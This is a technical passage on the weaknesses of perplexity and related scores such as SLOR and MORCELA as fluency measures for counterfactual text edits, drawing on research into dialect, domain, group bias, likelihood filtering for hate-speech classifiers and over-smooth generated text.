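It is unclear how many texts scored worse after their last punctuation mark was removed. The paper gives a "normal ratio" of 12.5%. In the repetition experiment, this term means the share of texts whose perplexity rose. If it means the same here, only one text in eight scored worse, and that small minority produced the whole increase. But it could also mean the share of texts on which perplexity behaved as a good measure should, in which case it behaved badly on seven in eight. Perplexity rose in four of the six printed examples and fell in two, which doesn't settle the question. In two of the four where it rose, the "last punctuation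 mark" was an equals sign from a heading.

Trivial punctuation can substantially raise or lower a short text's score. Matching the final punctuation of both versions before scoring can reduce the problem. The share of edits whose perplexity rose and the median ratio are both safer summaries of the results than a mean.

### Correcting for rare words

An edit can also score badly because it mentions something people seldom write about. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, illustrate this with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but a language model will usually assign a lower probability to the one about Tuvalu. Names of social groups can have the same effect.

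A perplexity ratio doesn't help here because the rare word appears only in the edit, so its effect doesn't cancel out. Suppose "Tuvalu" is 200 times less probable than "France" at the end of that sentence, and the sentence has seven tokens, counting the full stop. The ratio is the seventh root of 200, or 2.13, so the edit fails a limit of 2.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, tries to correct for this by subtracting what the words would score on frequency alone:

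$$\text{SLOR}(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log u(t_i)}{n}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the scoring model's probability for the text, and $u(t_i)$ is the token's frequency in a large body of text, regardless of context. A higher SLOR is better. If "Tuvalu" is also 200 times rarer than "France" in general, the correction exactly offsets its lower probability, and the two sentences get the same SLOR.

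The correction can reverse a ranking. Take two invented ten-token sentences, one made of common words and one that includes rarer ones:

| | Common words | Rarer words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sentence | −40 | −46 |
| Sum of single-word log-probabilities | −70 | −78 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 55 | 99 |
| SLOR (higher is better) | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information between each token and the tokens before it. SLOR therefore measures how much the context helps to predict each token. A SLOR of 3.2 means that context makes the tokens about 25 times more probable, on geometric average, than their overall frequency would.

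Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed SLOR in 2012. In 2017, Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin published a comparison of SLOR with other ways of turning probabilities into predictions of how acceptable people find a sentence. SLOR predicted the ratings best for the older kinds of language model that Lau and colleagues tried, according to *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024). *Frequency, Acceptability, and Selection* (2020) describes their results as well above simple baselines but generally well short of human performance. However, *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR did poorly with the models used in that study, and added other versions of the correction.

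Kann and colleagues tested SLOR as a fluency measure on 2,955 sentences that four automatic systems had shortened. Three to five people rated the fluency of each sentence. The researchers scored the sentences with two language models trained on news, one working with whole words and the other with word pieces, as GPT-2 does. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with the human ratings.

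| Score | Whole words | Word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| SLOR | 0.454 | 0.437 |
| Average log-probability | 0.403 | 0.413 |
| Perplexity | 0.325 | 0.344 |

Only part of SLOR's large apparent lead over perplexity comes from its frequency correction, which accounts for the step from the middle row to the top one. That step is 0.05 with whole words and 0.02 with word pieces, perhaps because splitting a rare word into more common pieces already corrects for some of its rarity. The rest of the lead arises because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. The last two rows therefore rank the sentences identically, but the exponential stretches the worst scores, and this kind of correlation is sensitive to extreme values.

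Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2020), in *GenAug*, used SLOR as their main fluency measure for generated customer reviews, ahead of perplexity. They took word frequencies from the same two million reviews they had used to fine-tune the scoring model. When a model's training data isn't public, researchers need another source of word frequencies. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses word counts from Wikipedia with GPT-2, and Hu and colleagues used a sample of web pages. A word that is common in reviews but rare in Wikipedia will get a different correction depending on the source.

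SLOR also divides by the number of tokens, so it doesn't fix the length problem, and it makes the repetition problem worse. Repeating the sentence of common words from the table, again with a probability of 0.9 for each repeated token, raises its SLOR from 3.0 to 4.9. The score rises because the copied tokens are almost certain in context, but the formula still corrects in full for how rare they are out of context.

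It also penalises rare words in the wrong place only lightly. A word that is exactly as improbable in context as it is in general contributes zero, however rare it is. In "salute wives lenders acknowledge", from the film-review edit quoted earlier, each word may contribute close to zero. That pulls down an average of 3, but the penalty is much smaller than perplexity's.

### Fitting the correction to human judgements

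SLOR subtracts the whole of the frequency term and divides by length, for every scoring model alike. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether those are the right amounts. Their score, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers:

$$\text{MORCELA}(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \beta\sum_{i}\log u(t_i) + \gamma}{n}$$

β sets how much of the frequency correction to apply, and γ adds a bonus that is larger for shorter sentences. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated β and γ by regression from human ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, and tested the result on held-out sentences. They did this for two language model families, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and OPT (up to 30 billion).

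MORCELA matched the ratings better than SLOR did for every model. The correlation rose most, by 0.17, with the two largest Pythia models. Tjuatja and colleagues say that this closes 46% of the gap to the agreement between two groups of people, which was 0.86. The correlation must therefore have risen from about 0.49 to about 0.66.

Larger models need less correction for frequency, though all the models still needed a substantial one. Every fitted β was below 1, and β was lower for the models that matched human ratings better, which were mostly the larger ones. This is probably because larger models are better at predicting rare words from context. A chemical name is rare in general but not in a paper about that chemical, so a model that uses the context will already give it a reasonable probability. Tjuatja and colleagues confirmed on about 100 million tokens of text that the log-probabilities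 of the larger Pythia models depend less on word frequency.

This can change which of two edits looks better. In the table of invented sentences, the one with rarer words is 6 points less probable, and its frequency term is 8 points lower. It scores higher only if 8β is greater than 6, which means β is above 0.75. SLOR ranks it higher, but a fitted score with β = 0.5 would rank the sentence of common words higher, as perplexity does.

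Length mattered more than frequency. Fitting β alone brought little or no improvement, whereas fitting γ alone matched the full formula for the smallest Pythia models and came close for others. All the fitted values of γ were positive, which means dividing by length gives short sentences scores that are too low. Wang and colleagues' results on short Wikipedia texts are consistent with this.

The fitted values come from English sentences that linguists wrote to illustrate points of grammar, and Tjuatja and colleagues caution that other data could give different values. Anyone using MORCELA on restaurant reviews should collect ratings of those reviews and refit it, which removes much of the convenience of an automatic score.

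### Why no correction makes unrelated texts comparable

Hu and colleagues tested whether such scores can separate grammatical sentences from unrelated ungrammatical ones. They pooled sentences from five English datasets and tried five scores, including SLOR and the average log-probability, with GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B. A random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. SLOR and the average log-probability did best. When the models compared two versions of a matched pair, they chose the grammatical one about 80% of the time.

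They argue that a sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people on Earth seldom write about several moons. SLOR corrects for rare words but not for unusual content. The two sentences in a matched pair mean nearly the same thing, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar. In line with this, Hu and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the two sentences were less closely related when their meanings were further apart.

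A counterfactual text changes the meaning on purpose, so the original and its edit are never fully matched. If reviews mention rude waiters more or less often than friendly ones, that difference will affect the score. Two rewrites that both make the waiter friendly match each other much more closely. Perplexity is therefore more dependable for choosing between versions of the same edit than for deciding whether a single edit is good enough.

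## How domain and the edited concept distort the score

Perplexity also depends on the kind of writing the scoring model learned from. GPT-2 learned from web pages, so it tends to give low probabilities to specialist, informal and dialect writing, even when it is unedited human text. Comparing an edit with its original removes much of this problem if both are the same kind of writing. The comparison doesn't help when the edit moves the text towards something rarer in the scoring model's training data, for instance by changing the dialect or naming a different social group.

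### Genuine writing with poor scores

Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, built an editor that switches the gender of the people in a text, and measured fluency as perplexity under a small version of GPT-2. Unedited professional biographies had a perplexity of 56.6, while unedited comments from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments for research on toxic language, had 100.8. They found the higher figure surprising for text that people wrote, and attributed it to spelling and grammar mistakes. Slang and short comments may also contribute, and the average perplexity doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

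A perplexity ceiling that suits one domain can therefore be wrong for another. *LegalWiz* (2025) describes a system that plants contradictions in legal documents and rejects any document with a GPT-2 perplexity above 22. That limit may be reasonable for its documents, which are long, formal and written by a language model. The average biography and the average comment would exceed it even unedited, although their scores came from a smaller model, which probably raised them somewhat.

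The ratio of edited to original perplexity varied less between the two domains. A dictionary-based editor that swapped gendered words and first names raised perplexity by 6% on the biographies and 9% on the comments. A version that left the names alone raised it by 29% on the biographies but only 4% on the comments, probably because biographies contain many names, and "his" is improbable soon after "Laura".

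### Dialect and language

Dialect raises perplexity too. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher models, found that tweets from a collection associated with African American users had higher perplexity than tweets from a collection associated with White users at every model size. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap didn't close. *Classist Tools* (2024) found that lower-class speakers in British and American shows had higher perplexity under Llama 2 and Mistral.

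Those comparisons use different texts for each group, so differences in topic could explain some of the gap. Matched pairs avoid this problem. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) hid phrases in African American English sentences and in their mainstream equivalents. The hidden phrases generally had higher perplexity in the African American English versions, especially the verb phrases.

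*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also used matched pairs, and compared dialect with randomly damaged versions of the standard English text. The table gives the typical perplexity ratio to standard English across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

| Version of the standard English text | Tweets | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 2.89 | 1.65 |
| 5% of characters replaced at random | 2.33 | 1.36 |
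| 5% of characters deleted | 3.06 | 1.43 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 9.64 | 2.06 |
| Every other letter capitalised | 0.38 | 0.92 |

On the reasoning questions, dialect raised perplexity more than deleting one character in twenty did. Text with alternating capitals scored better than normal text, probably because the tokenizer cuts it into many small pieces, some of them easy to predict.

The tweets show how a ratio can depend on the direction of an edit. People wrote the tweets in African American English, and others rewrote them in standard English. An edit from standard English to the dialect would have a typical ratio of 2.89 and fail a limit of 2. The reverse edit would have a ratio of about 0.35 and pass.

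However, dialect doesn't always score as badly as damaged text. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports an average perplexity of 339 for African American English and 882 for artificially noisy text. Whether dialect scores better or worse than noisy text depends on how much noise there is.

Comparisons between languages are less reliable still. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used language models to edit texts in six languages and scored the results with mGPT, because GPT-2 was trained on English. They also scored the original texts, which had the same content in every language. On SIB200, a set of sentences sorted by topic, the originals' average perplexity was 33.6 in German, 45.1 in English and 51.5 in Arabic. On XNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence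 follows from another, Hindi originals had the lowest average (66.9) and English originals the highest (104.3). If the maximum allowed perplexity on SIB200 were 40, an average German original would pass but an average English one would not.

The edited texts in Hindi had the lowest perplexity, which Wang, Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign of superior fluency. Their translation test gives a reason for doubt. When the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 translated its English XNLI edits into Hindi, perplexity was only 9.4, but native speakers rated the translations 24 out of 100 for preserving the meaning. Its Spanish translations had a perplexity of 52.2 and a rating of 88. The raters judged meaning rather than fluency and saw only ten texts per language, but the translations with lower perplexity were clearly not the better ones.

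Tokenization may explain part of this. When Yang machine-translated the English tweets into Khmer, their perplexity fell to 5% of the original, though the models almost certainly don't handle Khmer better than English. Tokenizers often split less common scripts into many small pieces, which can lower perplexity, as in the earlier five-token example.

### What fine-tuning the scoring model repairs

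Researchers can continue training the scoring model on text from the domain, so that ordinary jargon no longer worsens the score. *BioMamba* (2024) reports that such training lowered perplexity on biomedical text by 7% to 11%, for example from 9.41 to 8.42. The training mixture also included general text, and perplexity on ordinary web pages changed by at most about 1%.

Without such a mixture, the model can get much worse at predicting other kinds of text. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) found that GPT-2 gave very high perplexities to Wikipedia text after further training on clinical notes. If an edit replaces a clinical phrase with plain language, perplexity could therefore rise even though the new wording is clear and correct.

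A specialist model isn't necessarily a better scorer either. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) tested general and medical models on chest X-ray reports. BioGPT, a biomedical model, did worse than every general model of similar size, while a GPT-2 trained on biomedical papers did better than those general models. Adding a start marker to the text raised BioGPT's perplexity from 38.7 to 80.3. The safe way to choose a scoring model is to test it on real, unedited text from the domain.

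Even a well-chosen specialist model measures how typical a text is of the domain, not how well it reads. *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (2023) explicitly uses perplexity this way, fine-tuning GPT-2 on clinical notes to measure how predictable each note is. A formulaic note will score better than a careful account of an unusual patient. *OpenHospital* (2026) takes a perplexity of 5.75 under a medical model as evidence that its synthetic patient records match professional clinical writing. Supporting that claim would also require the score of real records under the same model, since repetitive or very simple text can score well too.

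Fine-tuning the scoring model still leaves other problems. An edited text can match the style of its domain but misuse a technical term, as financial experts have complained. The model also learns the domain's imbalances, such as how often reviews call waiters rude. If the training set includes the originals, the model may partly memorise them, which would make every edit look worse by comparison.

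### When the concept itself changes the probability

An edit can be grammatical, in the right dialect and suited to its domain, and still score badly because it mentions something unusual, as the sentence about Tuvalu did. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares generated continuations, and the one with the highest perplexity was short and well formed but used the word "carrot" to describe a sound.

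In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) measure such differences. Their dataset, HolisticBias, combines nearly 600 descriptions of people with 26 sentence templates and a list of nouns such as "grandmother" to produce about 460,000 sentences. The descriptions fall into 13 categories, or axes, such as ability and nationality.

Likelihood Bias measures bias in GPT-2 along an axis such as ability or nationality. For every pair of descriptions on the axis, a test checks whether sentences with one tend to have higher perplexity than sentences with the other. The axis's Likelihood Bias is the share of pairs with a statistically significant difference. For the template "I love [group].", it was 75% for ability and 38% for nationality. The measure ignores how large the differences are, so more sentences per description would probably raise it.

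Some of their examples show how much perplexity depends on word choice. Among the ability terms, GPT-2 gave "able-bodied" one of the lowest perplexities and "non-disabled" one of the highest, although the two mean nearly the same thing. A perplexity ceiling might therefore accept a swap to "able-bodied" but reject the same swap to "non-disabled". The surrounding sentence also matters, as perplexities varied much more between descriptions in "I love", "I like" and "I hate" sentences than in neutral ones.

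A screen for edited text would thus treat as poor fluency the same difference in perplexity that this work counts as bias. Smith and colleagues define bias simply as a difference between groups and say that some differences are harmless. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes HolisticBias as one of the most comprehensive datasets of its kind, but cautions that isolated sentences with explicit group names may miss bias that depends on context.

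Word frequency must account for some of the differences. *ROBBIE* (2023) counted the HolisticBias terms in several training datasets. A term for race or ethnicity appeared in 0.94% of documents on average, and a term for gender or sex in 0.14%. SLOR corrects only for this frequency effect.

### A filter for hate-speech classifiers

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) uses these contextual differences to filter counterfactuals. Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless posts for mentioning a group that hateful posts also mention. A common remedy is to swap the group's name for another and train the classifier to give both versions similar scores. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues object that this makes sense only if the groups are interchangeable in that sentence. A demand that Mexicans go back to their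 countries is still hate speech if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", but they argue that replacing it with "women" changes the label.

Their method has three steps:

1. Replace the group term in a post with each of the others on a list of 77, which includes religions, nationalities, genders and political groups.
2. Compute the log-probability of every version with the smallest GPT-2.
3. Keep only the versions that are at least as probable as the original.

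This is the no-fall rule described earlier. During training, the kept versions add a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{x}\ell(x) + \lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{x'\,\text{kept}}|g(x)-g(x')|$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the classification loss on a post, $g$ is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, and λ, which they set to 0.2, controls the weight of the penalty.

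They first tried the filter on about two million posts from the social network Gab that each mentioned one group. In 2.9% of the posts, the original term was the most probable of the 77 terms, compared with about 1.3% expected by chance. They regard these posts as stereotyped, and the filter keeps no swaps for these posts unless another term ties for first place.

Two checks with human annotators followed. In the first, three annotators saw 500 such posts with the group term blanked out and had to pick it from four options. They were right 74.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the second, annotators saw 250 posts with two possible swaps each and chose the one that better preserved the hate speech and the likelihood of the sentence. They agreed with GPT-2's choice in 63.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

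The first result is good evidence that GPT-2 picks up associations that people also recognise. The second, which tests the actual task of choosing between swaps, is weaker support for the filter. The annotators agreed with one another fairly well on that task, so their disagreements with GPT-2 are unlikely to come from unclear questions. They were the paper's own authors, who chose themselves for their experience with hate speech, though they hadn't seen these posts before.

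The main experiment compared seven ways of training a BERT classifier on posts from Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table shows four of them. A higher F1 means better classification. The gaps measure how much the classifier's scores differ between versions of a sentence that name different groups, so lower is better.

| Swaps used in training | Gab: F1 | Gap, neutral sentences | Gap, stereotyped sentences | Stormfront: F1 | Gap, neutral sentences | Gap, stereotyped sentences |
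|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 1.99 | 2.22 | 78.5 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Random words | 66.5 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 80.6 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| All groups, non-hateful posts only | 70.0 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 77.6 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Swaps that pass the filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 82.0 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The filtered swaps gave the smallest gaps in all four comparisons without lowering F1. Other fairness measures mostly improved too. False alarms became more even across groups on ordinary *New York Times* articles, but the share of hateful posts that the classifier caught became slightly less even on Stormfront. The paper's appendix and main text describe different calculations of the gap, so the ranking is more informative than the exact sizes.

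These results support using the filter to choose training examples, but they don't show that it is a good way to choose test examples. To measure the gaps, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues put all their group terms into the stereotyped sentences without applying the filter.

### What the filter does to a concept effect

Suppose researchers want to know how much a classifier's output changes when a post names a different group. They have 100 edited posts, 60 neutral and 40 stereotyped, and a likelihood filter removes some of them. In this invented example, the kept and rejected edits within each type have the same average effect.

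| Context | Edits | Average effect | Edits that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 0.02 | 55 | 92% |
| Stereotyped | 40 | 0.20 | 10 | 25% |
| All, before the filter | 100 | 0.092 | – | – |
| All, after the filter | – | 0.048 | 65 | 65% |

The average over all the edits is (60 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.092. After the filter it is (55 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.20) / 65 = 0.048, about half as large. The average falls because the filter removed most of the stereotyped posts, which were 40% of the edits before it and 15% after. The classifier's response to each remaining post is the same as before.

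In general, the size of the shift depends on how passing the filter relates to the effect:

$$\text{filtered average} - \text{full average} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{pass},\ \text{effect})}{\text{share that pass}}$$

If passing is unrelated to the effect, the covariance is zero and the filter does not bias the average. Here the covariance is −0.029, and dividing it by 0.65 gives the fall of 0.044. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the same kinds of post would keep failing.

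The rule of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also selects swaps by their direction. Take a post about terrorism that could name either Muslims or Christians, and suppose GPT-2 assigns the Muslim version a higher probability. The rule would then keep a swap from Christians to Muslims but reject the reverse. An average over the kept swaps would therefore mostly describe changes towards the group that GPT-2 associates with the context.

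### Whether to remove improbable edits

The case for filtering is that some swaps aren't fair comparisons. If a classifier scores the sentence about Mexicans and the sentence about women differently, it may be responding correctly to a change in meaning, in which case the difference isn't bias. If many of the 40 stereotyped edits in the example are like this, 0.092 overstates the bias. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues make this point about evaluation as well as training, and warn that unlikely swaps can mislead a fairness test.

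Low probability under GPT-2 is a poor test of whether a comparison is fair. It reflects stereotypes in GPT-2's training data, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues openly rely on those stereotypes. If the studied model learned similar ones, it may respond most strongly to a group's name in the sentences that a filter removes for low probability. A researcher looking for that response could then report a small effect because the filter had hidden most of it.

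Research on dialect suggests that this is a real danger. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) compared reasoning questions in standard English and African American English. The dialect versions had higher perplexity, and the models did worse on them. Damaging the standard versions until their perplexity rose also hurt performance, but in the large models it did so less than dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, noisy text had higher perplexity than African American English but evoked weaker stereotypes. High perplexity alone doesn't seem to explain either effect, yet a strict perplexity screen would have removed many of the dialect texts. The same control would work for other concepts. Researchers could damage some originals until their perplexity rises as much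 as the edits raised it, then check whether the studied model's output changes by a similar amount.

Researchers who filter can show how the filter selects edits by reporting how many they tried and how many passed for each value of the concept, such as each group term or dialect. An overall pass rate of 65% hides the difference between 92% and 25%. Where possible, they should also split the rates by type of context and direction of the edit. They should then report the estimate with and without the filter. If the two estimates are close, filtering has little effect on the average. If they are as far apart as 0.092 and 0.048, someone needs to read a sample of the rejected edits and judge whether they are incoherent or merely uncommon.

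Reweighting can sometimes undo the selection. In the example, giving the ten surviving stereotyped edits 40% of the total weight brings the average back to 0.092. This works only if the surviving edits give similar results to the rejected edits of the same type, and it can't restore a type of context where no edits passed. It would therefore do little for the Gab posts whose original term was the most probable, because hardly any of them would have a swap left to reweight.

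## When edited text scores better than human writing

People don't write the most predictable text possible, so an edit can have lower perplexity than human writing because it is blander or more repetitive. Comparisons of editing methods usually treat lower perplexity as better, and most rules for accepting edits set only an upper limit on perplexity, which lets such edits through.

### Why the most probable sequence is not a typical one

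Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every flip. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is 13%. Getting exactly 90 heads is therefore about 5,000 times as likely as getting 100.

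The average negative log-probability per flip, which corresponds to the average loss per token in a text, differs between the two:

$$\text{all heads: } -\log 0.9 = 0.105 \qquad \text{90 heads: } -(0.9\log 0.9 + 0.1\log 0.1) = 0.325$$

The second figure is the coin's entropy, which is the average loss to expect. About 97% of runs have between 4 and 16 tails, so their loss is between 0.19 and 0.46. The lowest possible loss is 0.105, but a run with that loss would be good reason to doubt that the flips were genuine.

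Information theorists call the sequences whose average loss is close to the entropy the typical set. For a sequence $x$ of length $n$, entropy $H$ and a small margin ε, the condition is:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\log p(x) - H\right| \le \varepsilon$$

For long enough sequences, nearly all the probability lies in this set, even though the single most probable sequence is outside it. The proof covers coin flips and some more complicated processes, but not ordinary language models, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether good text behaves the same way.

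### The same pattern in text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had the large version of GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages in several ways. They then used the same model to compute the perplexity of its continuations and of the human-written text.

| How the continuation came about | Perplexity | Ends in a repeating loop |
|---|---|---|
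| People wrote it | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| GPT-2, most probable word at every step | 1.5 | 74% |
| GPT-2, search for the most probable continuation | 1.5 | 29% |
| GPT-2, random draws from the whole vocabulary | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, random draws from the likeliest words only | 13.1 | 0.4% |

The two methods that aim for high probability produce text with by far the lowest perplexity, but it often repeats itself in loops. Text drawn at random from the whole vocabulary has higher perplexity than human text and tends to be incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that a good method should produce text with perplexity close to that of human writing. They suspect that human text doesn't have the lowest possible perplexity because people avoid stating the obvious, and so keep choosing words that are less predictable but more informative.

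Reader ratings follow a similar curve. For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 machine-written continuations of widely varying probability. Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and fell above that. If the continuations were 30 tokens long, as in the paper's main experiment, −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. In one of the paper's examples, a reasonable continuation of a football report has a log-probability of −74, while one that mostly copies the report's opening has a log-probability of −14.

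Meister and colleagues tested the comparison with entropy more directly, using machine-written stories and news summaries. For each story prompt or article, they drew 100 texts from the model to estimate the expected log-probability and its standard deviation. The human-written text and the three machine texts that readers rated highest fell within one standard deviation of the expected value more often than random draws did. Texts within this range had higher average ratings than texts outside it. But fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than this range, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence that readers rate very predictable text lower than that they rate very surprising text lower.

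*Mirostat* (2020), a method for generating text, uses the same idea. It adjusts the number of candidate words at each step to hold perplexity near a chosen value instead of pushing it as low as possible.

### CEval: low perplexity and poor quality together

These experiments concern text that a model writes freely. An edited text keeps much of its original wording, which limits how predictable it can become. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) provides evidence on edits with a benchmark that reports both perplexity and a separate quality score.

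They used 488 film reviews from IMDB, a film website, and sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The aim was to change the output of a BERT classifier, which had an accuracy of 89% on the reviews and 90% on the sentence pairs. They compared four automatic methods with human edits:

- **MiCE** masks the words that most affect the classifier and has T5 fill the gaps.
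- **CREST** also uses T5 to fill gaps, but a separately trained model chooses the words to mask.
- **GBDA** searches for word replacements that change the classifier's output, with a penalty for poor fluency.
- **LLaMA-2** receives a simple prompt with one example and has no access to the classifier.

The perplexities were computed with GPT-2. ChatGPT graded grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5, and the quality column is the average of the three scores.

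| Editor | IMDB: perplexity | Quality | Label changed | SNLI: perplexity | Quality | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 52.4 | 2.93 | 85% | 72.1 | 3.58 | 75% |
| Experts | 56.2 | 2.96 | 81% | – | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 | 41.3 | 3.14 | 70% | 57.0 | 3.63 | 39% |
| CREST | 44.7 | 2.27 | 71% | 60.9 | 2.72 | 39% |
| MiCE | 62.1 | 2.77 | 100% | 160 | 3.33 | 85% |
| GBDA | 84.1 | 2.30 | 97% | 143 | 2.16 | 94% |

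On IMDB, CREST has the second-lowest perplexity and the lowest quality. Without CREST, the rankings by perplexity and by quality would differ only in the order of the two human groups. On SNLI, MiCE has the highest perplexity but a quality score of 3.33, well above CREST's 2.72. SNLI sentences are short, so a few extreme perplexity scores may have pulled up MiCE's average.

The paper doesn't explain CREST's low perplexity, but the size of its edits may have contributed. Among the edits that changed the label, CREST's differed from the original review by about 70 tokens on average, LLaMA-2's by 74 and the human ones by 25 to 29. The two methods that replaced the most human wording with a model's wording also had the lowest perplexities. CREST's edits could still read oddly, as with the phrase "quantum-sensical thriller" in a review of a film about quantum mechanics. A few such phrases hardly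 affect a score averaged over a whole review.

The methods with low perplexity also changed the classifier's label less often. A researcher who kept the edits with the lowest perplexity might therefore favour edits that affect the classifier less. The human editors didn't always change the label either, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute partly to the classifier's weaknesses.

### LLaMA-2's advantage over people

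LLaMA-2's edits had lower perplexity than the human ones and higher marks from ChatGPT on both datasets. The model's edits may actually be cleaner, because film reviews contain slang and clumsy sentences, which a human editor who changes as little as possible will leave in place. Nguyen and colleagues raise another possibility, that language models may be biased when they evaluate text. Their benchmark has no human ratings of quality, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

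They also had a second language model, Mistral-7B, score all the edits. The two models mostly agreed on the ranking of methods, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 1. With six editors, 0.89 means that two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places. Agreement on individual texts was weaker, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.7. On IMDB, Mistral also scored LLaMA-2 higher than either human group, and CREST and GBDA tied for last place. But on SNLI, it scored the crowdworkers slightly higher than LLaMA-2 for cohesiveness and fluency.

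Quality scores can also depend on the concept that an edit changes. Mistral scored sentence pairs higher when the second sentence follows from the first than when the two contradict each other. For LLaMA-2's edits, average cohesiveness was 4.29 when the second sentence follows and 2.01 when it contradicts the first. For the crowdworkers' edits, the averages were 4.08 and 3.06.

Nguyen and colleagues had expected this difference and treat it as evidence that Mistral's marks make sense, since contradictory sentences fit together less well. But it is a problem for someone measuring a concept effect, because an edit that correctly turns agreement into contradiction will tend to lose marks for doing what the researcher wanted. The gap of 2.28 points for LLaMA-2 is larger than the range of Mistral's average cohesiveness marks across editors on SNLI, which ran from 2.10 to 3.77. Comparing edits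 with the same target label avoids this problem.

### Rebuilt biographies and over-smooth rewrites

Automatically rewriting a text can lower its perplexity even when the rewrite isn't meant to change the content. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) reports perplexity scores for the biographies described earlier, which a program turned into lists of numbers and back into text. MiMiC and MiMiC+ are two methods of changing those numbers to switch the person's gender.

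| Text | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 104.7 | 22.6 |
| Rebuilt without an edit | 52.6 | 18.2 |
| Rebuilt after a MiMiC edit | 51.6 | 18.3 |
| Rebuilt after a MiMiC+ edit | 48.8 | 19.1 |

Rebuilding the text halved its perplexity under GPT-2 but lowered it by only a fifth under Mistral-7B. A researcher who flagged any ratio of rebuilt to original perplexity below 0.7 would therefore notice the problem with GPT-2 and miss it with Mistral-7B.

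Five annotators compared the edited biographies with the originals, and in most conditions they had no significant preference for either version. But when MiMiC or MiMiC+ changed a woman's biography to a man's, they found the originals significantly more readable.

An edit can make a text both more predictable and worse, as one printed example shows. In the original biography, a lawyer named Barry Wax was selected to Super Lawyers, a professional listing. The MiMiC version describes Ms. Wax as "selected by her peers to be selected by Florida Super Lawyers". It also adds areas of practice, such as bankruptcy and family law, that the original doesn't mention. If a classifier predicted a different profession for the edited biography, the invented details could be the reason.

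In *Please Make it Sound like Human*, Paneru (2026) reports a larger drop. He trained three models to rewrite AI-generated passages to resemble human writing, then scored 1,390 rewrites with GPT-2. The human passages had a perplexity of 23.7, while Mistral-7B's rewrites had a perplexity of 9.0. Paneru interprets the lower score as a sign that the text is too smooth and predictable to be typical of people.

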